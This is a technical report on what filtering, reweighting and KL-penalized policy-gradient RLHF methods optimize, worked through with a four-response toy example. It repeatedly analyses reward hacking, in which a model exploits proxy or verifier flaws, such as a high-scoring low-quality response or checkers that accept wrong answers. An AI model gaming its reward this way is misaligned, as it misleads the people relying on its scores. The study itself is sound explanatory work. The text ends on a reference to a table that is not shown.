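# What Filtering and Reweighting Methods Optimize, Compared with Policy-Gradient RLHF

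## Background: samples, rewards and distance from the starting model

Developers usually build a large language model in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a large body of text, and post-training then changes how it responds, often using a reward, a number that scores each response. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers sample responses from the model, score them, and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Standard RLHF adjusts them using a policy gradient, an estimate of the direction in parameter space along which average reward rises fastest. Simpler methods drop the poor responses, or give the good ones more weight, and train on the result as if it were ordinary text. Two methods that use the same reward can have different target models, move the model different distances from its starting point,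 and exploit the reward's flaws to different degrees.

Given a prompt, a language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, therefore treat the model as a probability distribution over complete sequences. In reinforcement learning, a distribution over actions is called a policy, and here the action is the entire response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this makes the usual theory much simpler, because one prompt and one response normally make a complete episode with a single reward, and the response does not influence which prompt comes next.

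The reference model is the model before the training in question, typically one that can already follow instructions. It is the baseline for measuring how far training has moved the policy. It also limits what training can find, since a reward can only reinforce responses that the model or a person produces. Davis and Recht (2025) observe in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no refinement of the policy gradient will help if neither the starting model nor the engineer can generate a correct answer.

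### Proxy reward and true reward

One of the two main sources of rewards is a reward model, a neural network that learns from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns scores that predict their picks. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that annotators pick a response is a logistic function of its reward minus the other response's reward. When the noise parameter is one, annotators pick a response whose reward is one point higher about 73% of the time.

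A verifier is a program that marks a response right or wrong, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. It might compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open post-training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for RLHF that uses a verifier instead of a reward model.

Either score is a proxy reward, the number that training uses. The true reward is the quality that this number is meant to measure. Reward models measure it with considerable error. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of the pairs in the paper's own helpfulness test set. Agreement was 80.7% where annotators had found one response significantly better and 54.7%, little more than chance, where they saw almost no difference.

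Verifiers are also proxies, although they look safer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If those errors were random, they would only weaken the signal. Correct answers would still receive a higher average reward from the language model, 0.838 compared with 0.336 for wrong ones. An error that depends on a feature of the response, such as a keyword or a format, is more dangerous because a policy can learn to produce that feature.

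The average reward doesn't show when this happens. With a 0/1 reward, the average is the acceptance rate, the probability that a sample passes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) split that rate into correct responses and accepted errors in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, and note that the training objective depends only on their sum. For example, a policy with 50% correct responses and 10% accepted errors scores 0.60. A policy with 40% correct responses and 30% accepted errors scores 0.70, so it ranks higher under the training objective.

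The true reward is hard to pin down. Korbak and colleagues cite studies in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time, which makes a single ground truth for human preference doubtful. Experimenters often use a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy models on its labels, so they could measure the gold and proxy scores of any policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. This design gives clean measurements, but of agreement with the gold model rather than with people.

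Overoptimization is the regime in which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls. The condition for a proxy to rule this out is very strict. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this can hold only if one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses "reward hacking" in a narrower sense, to mean that the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the reference model it started from. A model can therefore be well into overoptimization without being worse than the reference model.

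### Four ways to use the scores

Best-of-n draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It runs entirely at inference time and does not change the model's parameters.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning samples several responses, keeps those that pass a test or rank highest, and fine-tunes the model on them by maximum likelihood. Touvron and colleagues used only this method for the earlier RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat, then added a policy-gradient stage. The term is used loosely, and Gao and colleagues give "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n, which selects a response without training on it.

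Reward-weighted regression keeps every sample and weights each one's contribution to the fine-tuning loss by a function of its reward. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces the method to 2007 work by Peters and Schaal, which built on 1997 work by Dayan and Hinton.

Policy-gradient RLHF samples from the current policy, takes a small step along the estimated gradient of expected reward, and samples again from the updated policy. Most implementations also subtract a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

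### KL divergence and its two directions

That penalty needs a measure of departure, and nearly everyone uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same responses,

D(p || q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The KL distance of a trained policy is D(policy || reference): draw responses from the policy, and average the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference model does. A KL distance of 0.69 nats means that this ratio is typically about two (its geometric mean is 2).

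Calling KL divergence a "distance" is convenient but inaccurate, as Lambert notes, because it lacks the formal properties of one. Swapping p and q changes the result and can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a target distribution gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a model can reach only two policies, one concentrated and one spread out.

| Policy | Probabilities | D(target to policy), nats | D(policy to target), nats |
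|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| Spread out | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.116 | 0.154 |

For the concentrated policy, the third column is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.01) = 0.144, and the fourth is 0.99 · log(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.1) = 0.071. Minimizing D(target || policy) selects the spread-out policy, while minimizing D(policy || target) selects the concentrated one.

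The two directions differ because they average over different distributions. D(target || policy) averages over the target, so a response that the target includes and the policy nearly omits adds a lot to the divergence. If the policy dropped the rarer outcome entirely, this divergence would be infinite. D(policy || target) averages over the policy's own responses, so an outcome that the policy never produces adds nothing. Dropping the rarer outcome would make this divergence only log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. Textbooks therefore call the first direction mass-covering and the second mode-seeking.

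A forward-KL fit trains the policy to minimize D(target || policy). This divergence is the sum of a term that depends only on the target and the average of −log policy(y) over samples from the target. Training can change only the second term, and minimizing it is maximum likelihood, the ordinary fine-tuning loss. So any method that fine-tunes on selected or weighted samples makes a forward-KL fit to the distribution those samples represent. KL-regularized policy gradients make a reverse-KL fit, which minimizes D(policy || target) using samples from the policy itself.

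Both descriptions are tendencies and can mislead. Lambert reviews experiments in which supervised fine-tuning, the forward-KL method, caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, even though a mass-covering fit might be expected to preserve more of what a model already knows.

### What it means to ask what a method optimizes

Asking what a method optimizes can mean asking which function the average update increases, which distribution over responses is optimal, or how training fits the model to that distribution. The answer to one of these questions does not always determine the answers to the others.

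Each training step uses random samples, but if its average direction is the gradient of some function, the method optimizes that function. Davis and Recht identify the function for several algorithms with 0/1 rewards. REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient, optimizes the probability of a correct answer. Rejection sampling optimizes roughly the logarithm of that probability, and GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm common in training reasoning models, optimizes roughly the arcsine of the probability's square root. These functions weight prompts differently. On the logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 2% correct on a hard prompt counts as much as going from 40% to 80% on an easier one, but on the plain probability scale it counts a fortieth as much. A sufficiently flexible model maximizes all three functions by always answering correctly.

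The target distribution determines how the model should divide its probability among several correct answers. Korbak and colleagues show that maximizing expected reward alone, even with a perfect reward, puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, obtained by multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescaling them to sum to one. A strict filter's target is the reference distribution with the rejected responses removed and the rest rescaled. The penalty's D(policy || reference) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is easy to confuse with the fit's D(policy || target), which measures how far the policy still is from the target.

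A target is of little use if the model does not reach it. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) describes policy-gradient algorithms as alternating between constructing a better policy and projecting it back onto the policies the network can represent. A poor projection can lose the improvement. Even when the network could represent the target exactly, the direction of the KL divergence used to fit it can matter. A comparison in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that a reverse-KL fit can move probability onto only some of the target's likely outcomes within a few gradient steps. This matters in practice because real training runs stop after finitely many steps.

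Separating these questions helps diagnose a disappointing model. Its target may have been bad because the reward was wrong, or it may have been fit poorly to a good target. A better reward model fixes only a bad target. Not every question applies to every method. Best-of-n, for example, samples directly from its target, with no update or fitting.

### An example with four responses

This report uses the same toy example for each method because it makes these quantities easy to compute. The numbers are invented and are not evidence about how real models behave. There is one prompt, and the reference model can give four responses.

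| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 | −1 |

Response A is useless, B and C are equally good, and the proxy scores all three correctly. D exploits the proxy by getting the highest score despite having the lowest quality. The reference model's mean proxy reward is 0.50·0 + 0.30·1 + 0.15·1 + 0.05·2 = 0.55. Its mean true reward is 0.50·0 + 0.30·1 + 0.15·1 − 0.05·1 = 0.40.

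On the reference model's own samples, this proxy correlates reasonably well with the true reward, at about 0.38, because D, the only response on which the two disagree, makes up just one in twenty samples. The proxy becomes misleading when training makes D common. A policy that always gives D has the maximum proxy reward of 2 but a true reward of −1. This counts as reward hacking even in the narrower sense, because −1 is below the reference model's true reward of 0.40. The policy's KL distance from the reference model is log(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats.

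The best attainable true reward is 1, and a policy can reach it much closer to the reference model. A policy that gives only B and C, in the reference model's two-to-one proportion, reaches it at a KL distance of 0.80 nats. A policy that always gives B also reaches it, but at 1.20 nats. Losing C is a small case of mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on only a few of the good responses that the reference model could give. Neither reward reflects this loss.

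KL distance can also grow without any benefit. If B and C swap probabilities, so that B has 0.15 and C has 0.30, the policy moves 0.10 nats but both mean rewards stay the same. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behavior substantially. They therefore advise against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

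## A common frame: control as inference and expectation-maximization

Control as inference turns the search for good actions into a probability problem. We assume that a response has succeeded and infer which response it probably was, instead of looking for the one with the highest reward. This gives a distribution over responses that depends on the starting distribution and on how reward determines the probability of success. A single inequality involving that distribution leads both to fine-tuning on filtered or weighted samples and to KL-regularized policy gradients.

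### The success variable

Suppose that each response either succeeds or fails at random, and that success is more likely when the reward is higher. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, calls this yes-or-no outcome an optimality variable. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, apply the idea to language models by making the probability of success proportional to a weight, w, which is a non-negative, non-decreasing function of the reward. The success variable is only a device for turning rewards into probabilities, and is never sampled during training.

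By Bayes' rule, the distribution over responses given success is

posterior(y) = policy(y) · w(y) / E_policy[w],

where E_policy[w] is the average weight of responses from the policy. The policy is the prior here, the distribution before anyone learns whether the response succeeded. Three weights cover most of the methods in this report.

| Weight w | What E_policy[w] is | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
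| 0/1 reward | Acceptance rate | The policy restricted to accepted responses |
| Raw positive reward | Mean reward | The policy multiplied by reward and normalized |
| exp(reward/β) | Mean exponentiated reward | The policy tilted toward high reward |

The probability of success can only be proportional to the exponential weight, not equal to it, because exp(2) is 7.39 and no probability can exceed one. Levine therefore subtracts the largest reward from all the rewards. In the four-response example with β = 1, D then always succeeds, B and C succeed 37% of the time, and A succeeds 14% of the time. The posterior stays the same because the constant cancels. With raw rewards as weights, doubling them all also leaves the posterior unchanged, but adding 1 to each would bring in response A, which had a weight of zero.

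### The lower bound

The quantity to raise is log E_policy[w], which equals the log-probability of success up to a constant. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so the usual approach is to raise a lower bound instead. Take any distribution q over responses, then multiply and divide by it inside the sum:

log E_policy[w] = log Σ q(y) · [ policy(y) · w(y) / q(y) ]

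≥ Σ q(y) · log[ policy(y) · w(y) / q(y) ]

= E_q[log w] − D(q || policy).

The inequality in the middle is Jensen's inequality. The logarithm's curve bends downward, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The last line splits the logarithm into a part with the weight and a part with the ratio of q to the policy, whose average is a KL divergence. Statisticians call the result the evidence lower bound, where the "evidence" is the observation that the response succeeded.

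The gap between the two sides equals D(q || posterior), so the bound is tight when q is the posterior and loose otherwise. If q gives any probability to a response with zero weight, the bound still holds but is minus infinity, which makes it useless. *Weighted Maximum Likelihood for Controller Tuning* (Romero, Govil and colleagues, 2022) uses the equality between the gap and this divergence to tune the controller of a racing drone.

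### The E-step and the M-step

The bound depends on both q and the policy. Expectation-maximization (EM), a general statistical method that Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977, alternates between improving q and improving the policy.

The E-step holds the policy fixed and chooses the q that minimizes the gap, D(q || posterior). The best choice is the posterior itself, which is proportional to policy × w. With a language model, developers approximate this distribution by sampling from the policy and weighting each sample. With a 0/1 reward, this means discarding the failures.

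The M-step holds q fixed and changes the policy. Only the term −D(q || policy) depends on the policy, so the M-step minimizes D(q || policy). This is a forward-KL fit, and in practice it means maximizing the weighted sum of log-probabilities,

Σ w(y_i) · log policy(y_i),

over samples y_i from the old policy. It is ordinary fine-tuning with a weight on each example.

A round of the two steps cannot lower log E_policy[w]. After the E-step, the bound equals the old policy's log E_policy[w]. The M-step then raises the bound or leaves it unchanged, and the new policy's log E_policy[w] is at least as high as the bound. In the running example, with w = exp(reward), one round with a perfect fit raises log E_policy[w] from 0.74 to 1.14 and the mean proxy reward from 0.55 to 0.94.

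The guarantee assumes exact averages. With a few samples per prompt, the weighted data only approximate q, and fitting the policy to them can lower the true value of log E_policy[w]. EM can also stall at a local maximum or a saddle point. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* rules this out for positive raw rewards, but only for a policy that can take any form, which a neural network with shared parameters cannot.

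### Why log E[w] is not expected reward

With exponential weights, the two objectives can rank policies differently even on a single prompt. Suppose one policy always gives B, and another gives A 60% of the time and D 40% of the time. Their mean proxy rewards are 1 and 0.8, so expected reward is higher for the first. With w = exp(reward), however, log E[w] is 1 for the first and 1.27 for the second, because the exponential weights D's high score heavily enough to outweigh the frequent zeros from A. A policy free to take any form would end up always giving D under either objective, so the difference matters for policies that can't take that form or whose training stops before they reach it.

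When w is a 0/1 or raw reward, log E[w] is the logarithm of the mean reward. On one prompt, it ranks policies in the same order as the mean reward. Across several prompts, EM raises the average of the logarithms, so each prompt's gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by that prompt's mean reward. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this result for 0/1 rewards. In that case the mean reward is the probability of success, p, and dividing by p gives hard prompts more weight.

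The same paper expands the logarithm as a series:

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ].

In the expansion log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k ≥ 1, (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent samples all fail. The first term is p − 1, which is the usual expected-reward objective up to a constant, so expected reward is a first-order approximation to log-likelihood. The approximation is close for easy prompts, since at p = 0.9, p − 1 is −0.10 and log p is −0.105. At p = 0.01, they are −0.99 and −4.61, so on hard prompts most of the log-likelihood comes from the terms that expected reward omits.

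Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm is the better objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls it the principled choice because supervised learning already maximizes the log-probability of the right answer, and reports that a sample-based approximation to it outperformed GRPO in every setting tested. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer it. They point out that when a prompt has many correct responses, the logarithm of their total probability has no natural interpretation as a maximum-likelihood estimate, and they expect the best choice to vary by task. The experiments support using the logarithm on the tasks they cover, but they don't settle whether it is better in principle.

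A recipe can also fail to optimize the logarithm of expected reward because of how it normalizes. The posterior divides by E_policy[w] separately for each prompt. The training loss Singh and colleagues write down omits this division and sums reward × log-probability over all samples. With equal numbers of samples per prompt, a prompt with 80% success then contributes eight times as many accepted responses as a prompt with 10% success, and the first gradient step follows the gradient of expected reward itself. Averaging over the accepted responses within each prompt, as in the rejection sampling that Davis and Recht analyze, restores the logarithmic objective, at least approximately.

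### Holding the reference model fixed

In EM the trained model is the prior, and q is a temporary target. KL-regularized reinforcement learning uses the same bound with the roles exchanged. Keep the prior fixed at the reference model, let q be the policy in training, and set w = exp(reward/β). Since log w is reward/β, multiplying the bound by β gives

E_policy[reward] − β · D(policy || reference) ≤ β · log E_reference[exp(reward/β)].

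The left side is the KL-regularized objective. The right side doesn't depend on the policy at all, so it is a ceiling. The policy reaches it only when the gap is zero, which happens when the policy equals the posterior,

tilted(y) = reference(y) · exp(reward(y)/β) / E_reference[exp(reward/β)].

This proves that the tilted distribution is the optimum. The objective falls short of its upper bound by exactly β · D(policy || tilted), so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence D(policy || tilted).

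For the running example at β = 1, the calculation takes four multiplications and a division by their sum, 2.093.

| Response | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.15 | 2.72 | 0.408 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.05 | 7.39 | 0.369 | 0.18 |

B and C keep their two-to-one ratio because they have the same reward. D becomes about three and a half times as common. The mean proxy reward rises from 0.55 to 0.94, but the mean true reward rises only from 0.40 to 0.41, because the increase in D cancels most of the benefit of producing A less often. The KL distance is 0.20 nats.

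Comparing this policy with some others shows what the objective favors.

| Policy | Mean proxy reward | KL distance | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| B and C, two to one | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Always D | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The policy that gives only B and C has the best possible true reward, but at β = 1 it scores below the untrained reference model because dropping A entirely moves it 0.80 nats from the reference and raises proxy reward by only 0.45. A smaller β reduces the penalty for distance, but it also favors D, whose tilted probability is 0.42 at β = 0.5.

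Levine's tutorial mostly assumes a uniform prior over actions. The penalty then becomes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is, and the method is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning. Using a non-uniform prior, such as a reference model, doesn't fundamentally change the method, because one can add the prior's logarithm to the reward.

The exchange of roles also replaces a mass-covering fit with a mode-seeking one. Levine gives an example of how a mass-covering (forward-KL) fit can fail, in which a policy chooses a number and its distribution can have only one peak. If rewards are high at −1 and +1 and low at 0, the fit centers the peak on 0. Language models are less prone to this failure because they can give high probability to two different responses without giving much to anything in between. They can still fit a target badly when its good responses are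 hard to represent together.

Levine also warns that conditioning on success can make a policy too optimistic. If the environment is partly random, conditioning selects for good luck as well as good actions, and the resulting policy acts as though it controlled the luck. Fixing the environment's probabilities and letting only the policy vary prevents this. The problem doesn't arise when a model writes a single response, because each new token is added to the text so far, but it can arise when the task includes replies from users or unpredictable results from tools.

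### How the idea developed

The EM branch began with Dayan and Hinton's *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997). They mapped the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989 and that is not based on gradient ascent, onto a form of EM. This let them show conditions under which each update must increase the mean return, even when the parameters change a great deal. Gradient ascent normally offers no such guarantee for large changes.

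Their setting had no sequence of states. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time, an agent collects rewards at many steps, and its return is their discounted sum. Rewards therefore add, whereas the probabilities of independent successes multiply. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, resolved this mismatch by treating the process as if it stopped at a random time and gave a single 0/1 reward then. If the distribution of stopping times follows the discount factor γ, the probability of success equals (1 − γ) times the expected return, so EM on this likelihood raises the expected return itself. With exact calculations and a greedy M-step, the algorithm coincides with policy iteration, a classical planning method.

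A longer report later that year, Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey's *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs* (2006), mentions the alternative of exponentiating the rewards, which also resolves the mismatch by turning their sum into a product. When a language model receives one reward for a whole response, there is no sum to convert, but the two approaches still differ in whether they weight responses by the raw reward or by its exponential.

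Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, trained simulated robot arms with a reward that had no lower limit. EM requires positive rewards, and adding a constant could not guarantee that, so they passed the reward through an exponential function. The algorithm adjusted the function's scale as it learned, and in a small demonstration it learned four times faster than with a fixed scale. The M-step became a weighted regression, which gave the method its name.

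*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* shows that a strictly increasing transformation can change which policy is best. Peters and Schaal required the best policy to stay the same, and thought a strictly increasing transformation was enough to ensure this. But if the transformation is curved, the best policy can change when the same action sometimes earns a high return and sometimes a low one, for the same reason that the gamble between A and D beat always giving B. The paper's proof therefore allows only linear transformations.

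Levine's 2018 tutorial brought together a parallel line of work under a framework that exponentiates rewards and uses the policy as q. Levine traces this work back to Rudolf Kalman's 1960 results. He lists reward-weighted regression among "related but distinct" approaches because treating the reward itself as a likelihood does not directly give a well-defined probability model. He makes an exception for Toussaint and Storkey, whose construction does maximize expected return. Singh and colleagues later applied the EM branch to large language models.

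### How to analyze a training recipe

The frame also shows how close EM is to a policy gradient. Furmston and Barber (2012), in *Efficient Inference in Markov Control Problems*, observe that both average the gradient of the policy's log-probability over the same kind of reward-weighted distribution. A policy gradient uses the distribution from the current policy, while EM uses the one from the policy at the start of the round. The two distributions are identical at the first gradient step of an M-step, so taking one small step and then drawing new samples is a policy-gradient step on log E[w]. The updates diverge as the M-step continues on old samples. A recipe is therefore defined partly by how often it draws new samples, along with its weights and its fitting procedure.

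Four questions are enough to place most recipes:

1. Which distribution supplies the samples? It may be the reference model, the policy from the last round, the current policy, or people. Responses that it never produces cannot appear in the target.
2. What weight does each sample receive? This includes any filter, and whether the weights are normalized within each prompt. The sampling distribution times the weight gives the target distribution.
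3. In which direction does the fit run? Maximum likelihood on weighted samples is a forward-KL fit, and a KL-regularized policy gradient is a reverse-KL fit. Best-of-n has no fit.
4. How often do fresh samples replace the old ones? With a single batch from the reference model, the target stays fixed. If each round samples from the newly trained policy, the weight applies again on top of the previous round's, and the target moves.

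Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM is a convenient test of this frame. Once per round, it draws new samples from the previous round's model, weights each one 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, and fits a model to the weighted samples by minimizing forward KL. The target is thus the previous model restricted to correct answers. The loss has no penalty for distance from the reference model. Singh and colleagues instead limit drift by starting every round of fine-tuning from the original base model and stopping when the reward on held-out problems no longer improves.

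## Policy-gradient RLHF as the point of comparison

Policy-gradient RLHF, unlike ReST-EM, usually penalizes distance from the reference model. With this penalty, its target has an exact formula, which makes it a useful standard for judging filtering and reweighting. But many recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty, which makes their target much less definite.

### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

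The mean reward is the sum of policy(y) · reward(y) over all responses. Only the first factor depends on the model's parameters, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

∇E_policy[reward] = E_policy[ reward(y) · ∇log policy(y) ].

REINFORCE estimates this average from samples, raising the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. It does not differentiate the reward, so the reward can come from any program or person.

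Most implementations subtract a baseline b, a number that doesn't depend on the sampled response:

E_policy[ (reward(y) − b) · ∇log policy(y) ].

The advantage is the reward minus a baseline. Responses with rewards above the baseline become more likely, and the others become less likely. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient, because probabilities sum to one and E_policy[∇log policy(y)] is therefore zero, but a good baseline makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Lambert describes, the baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

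In the running example, suppose the policy has one adjustable logit (an unnormalized log-probability) per response. The average first step changes each logit in proportion to probability × (reward − 0.55), which is −0.275 for A, +0.135 for B, +0.068 for C and +0.073 for D. D has the highest proxy reward, but B's logit gets the largest increase because B is six times as common as D. D's increases grow as D becomes more common, and with exact gradients its probability eventually approaches 1.

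Sampling from a large model is expensive, so implementations often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the old policy that drew the batch. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio ρ = policy/old policy, and maximizes the average of

min( ρ · advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage ),

where clip holds ρ between the two limits. A sample stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved by more than a fraction ε in the direction its advantage favors. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient stays active and can bring it back. Language-model implementations usually apply the formula to each token, and PPO trains a second network to predict a baseline for each one.

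Clipping limits how much the policy changes on each batch but not how far it moves from the reference model over training, because it compares the policy only with the version that generated the latest batch. If each batch raised D's probability by 20%, the upper edge of the clipping range at ε = 0.2, sixteen batches would raise it from 0.05 to 0.92.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and sets

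advantage_i = (reward_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Each response's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward for the group of answers to the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight have the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective from the probability of success to the arcsine objective that Davis and Recht identified. Without that division, as Lambert shows, the advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor.

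### A reverse-KL fit to a fixed target

The KL-regularized objective falls short of a constant ceiling by exactly β · D(policy || tilted), as the derivation of the tilted distribution showed. The ceiling has no gradient, so

∇( E_policy[reward] − β · D(policy || reference) ) = −β · ∇D(policy || tilted).

Any increase in the objective reduces the policy's reverse KL divergence from the tilted distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, the standard technique of approximating a Bayesian posterior by optimizing a simpler distribution.

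The identity also holds for the weight on each sample. With the penalty included, REINFORCE weights a sample by

reward(y) − β · log( policy(y) / reference(y) ).

The definition of the tilted distribution implies that reward(y) equals β · log(tilted(y)/reference(y)) plus a constant. Substituting this into the KL-penalized reward gives β · log(tilted(y)/policy(y)) plus the same constant, which acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update. The update therefore raises the probability of responses that the policy gives less often than the tilted distribution does, and lowers the probability of those it gives more often.

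At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty is zero and doesn't change the average first step. At the tilted distribution for β = 1, the penalized reward is 0.74 for all four responses in the example, so none has an advantage over the others and the average update is zero.

The reward, the reference model and β determine this target before training begins. The learning rate, batch size and number of steps affect only how closely the policy approaches it. The reward and β affect the target only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

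A run that stops early may end far from the tilted distribution it is meant to reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy reaches a chosen KL distance. In such a run, the stopping rule may affect the final policy more than the tilted distribution does.

### Bayesian inference or reward maximization?

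Korbak and colleagues use this identity to argue that KL-penalized training should be described as variational inference rather than RL. In their account, training approximates the posterior, which is the tilted distribution. On this view, the penalty is part of the problem's definition, because without it there is no prior to update.

They argue against unpenalized RL because its optimum is degenerate and gives only the highest-scoring response. Better exploration would not help, because putting any probability on even a slightly worse response lowers the objective.

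They support this with what they call a double dissociation: RL without divergence minimization produces degenerate text, while divergence minimization without RL works well. They cite generative distributional control, which fits the model to a target distribution by minimizing forward KL and gets results comparable to KL-regularized RL. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution rather than because it maximizes reward.

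The degenerate-optimum argument applies only when there is a unique best response, which is rarely the case with a 0/1 reward. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the blog version of the paper, shows samples from a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The model collapsed into repeating the word as often as it could, although a single mention would have earned the same reward. Its objective had countless diverse optima, so the collapse must have come from the path training took.

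One commenter on the post questions whether collapse is bad at all, arguing that a model should usually converge to the single best output and that developers who want diversity should put it in the reward. This commenter values the penalty mainly because it preserves exploration and keeps the policy from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Another replies that if feedback on hard questions will never be reliable, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimizing bad feedback. Korbak answers that the dispute depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. The identity holds for either purpose, so it doesn't resolve the dispute.

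The Bayesian reading also guarantees little when β is small. In the running example at β = 0.1, the tilted distribution gives D a probability of 0.9996. Its KL distance from the reference model is 2.99 nats, compared with 3.00 for always giving D, and its mean true reward is almost −1. It is still a valid posterior, but the evidence far outweighs the prior. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes a related point about targets under the low penalties common in practice. With no penalty, there is no posterior. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the objective then doesn't determine how to divide probability among them, whereas any positive β preserves their proportions under the reference model.

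Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why mean reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance in RLHF runs that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. They add that it gives little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, including β.

### Where the penalty enters, and which gradient results

Implementations commonly estimate D(policy || reference) from samples using one of two estimators, K1 or K3. K1 is the log-ratio, log(policy/reference). K3 is reference/policy − 1 − log(reference/policy), which has the same average as K1 but is never negative and usually varies less.

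Standard PPO-based RLHF subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term and differentiates it. The two placements have different gradients even when the estimates have the same average. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that changing the parameters changes both the value of the estimate on a given response and the probability of drawing that response. Automatic differentiation of a loss treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it captures only the first effect.

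If K1 is used in the loss, its gradient is ∇log policy(y), which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise but does not keep the policy close to the reference. If K3 is used in the loss, its average gradient is that of D(reference || policy) instead of the intended D(policy || reference). A third estimate, half the squared log-ratio, gives the intended gradient on average when used in the loss, even though the average of the estimate is not the KL divergence.

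Tang and Munos show that when the penalty is D(reference || policy), the optimal policy is β · reference(y)/(λ − reward(y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table shows this policy for the running example.

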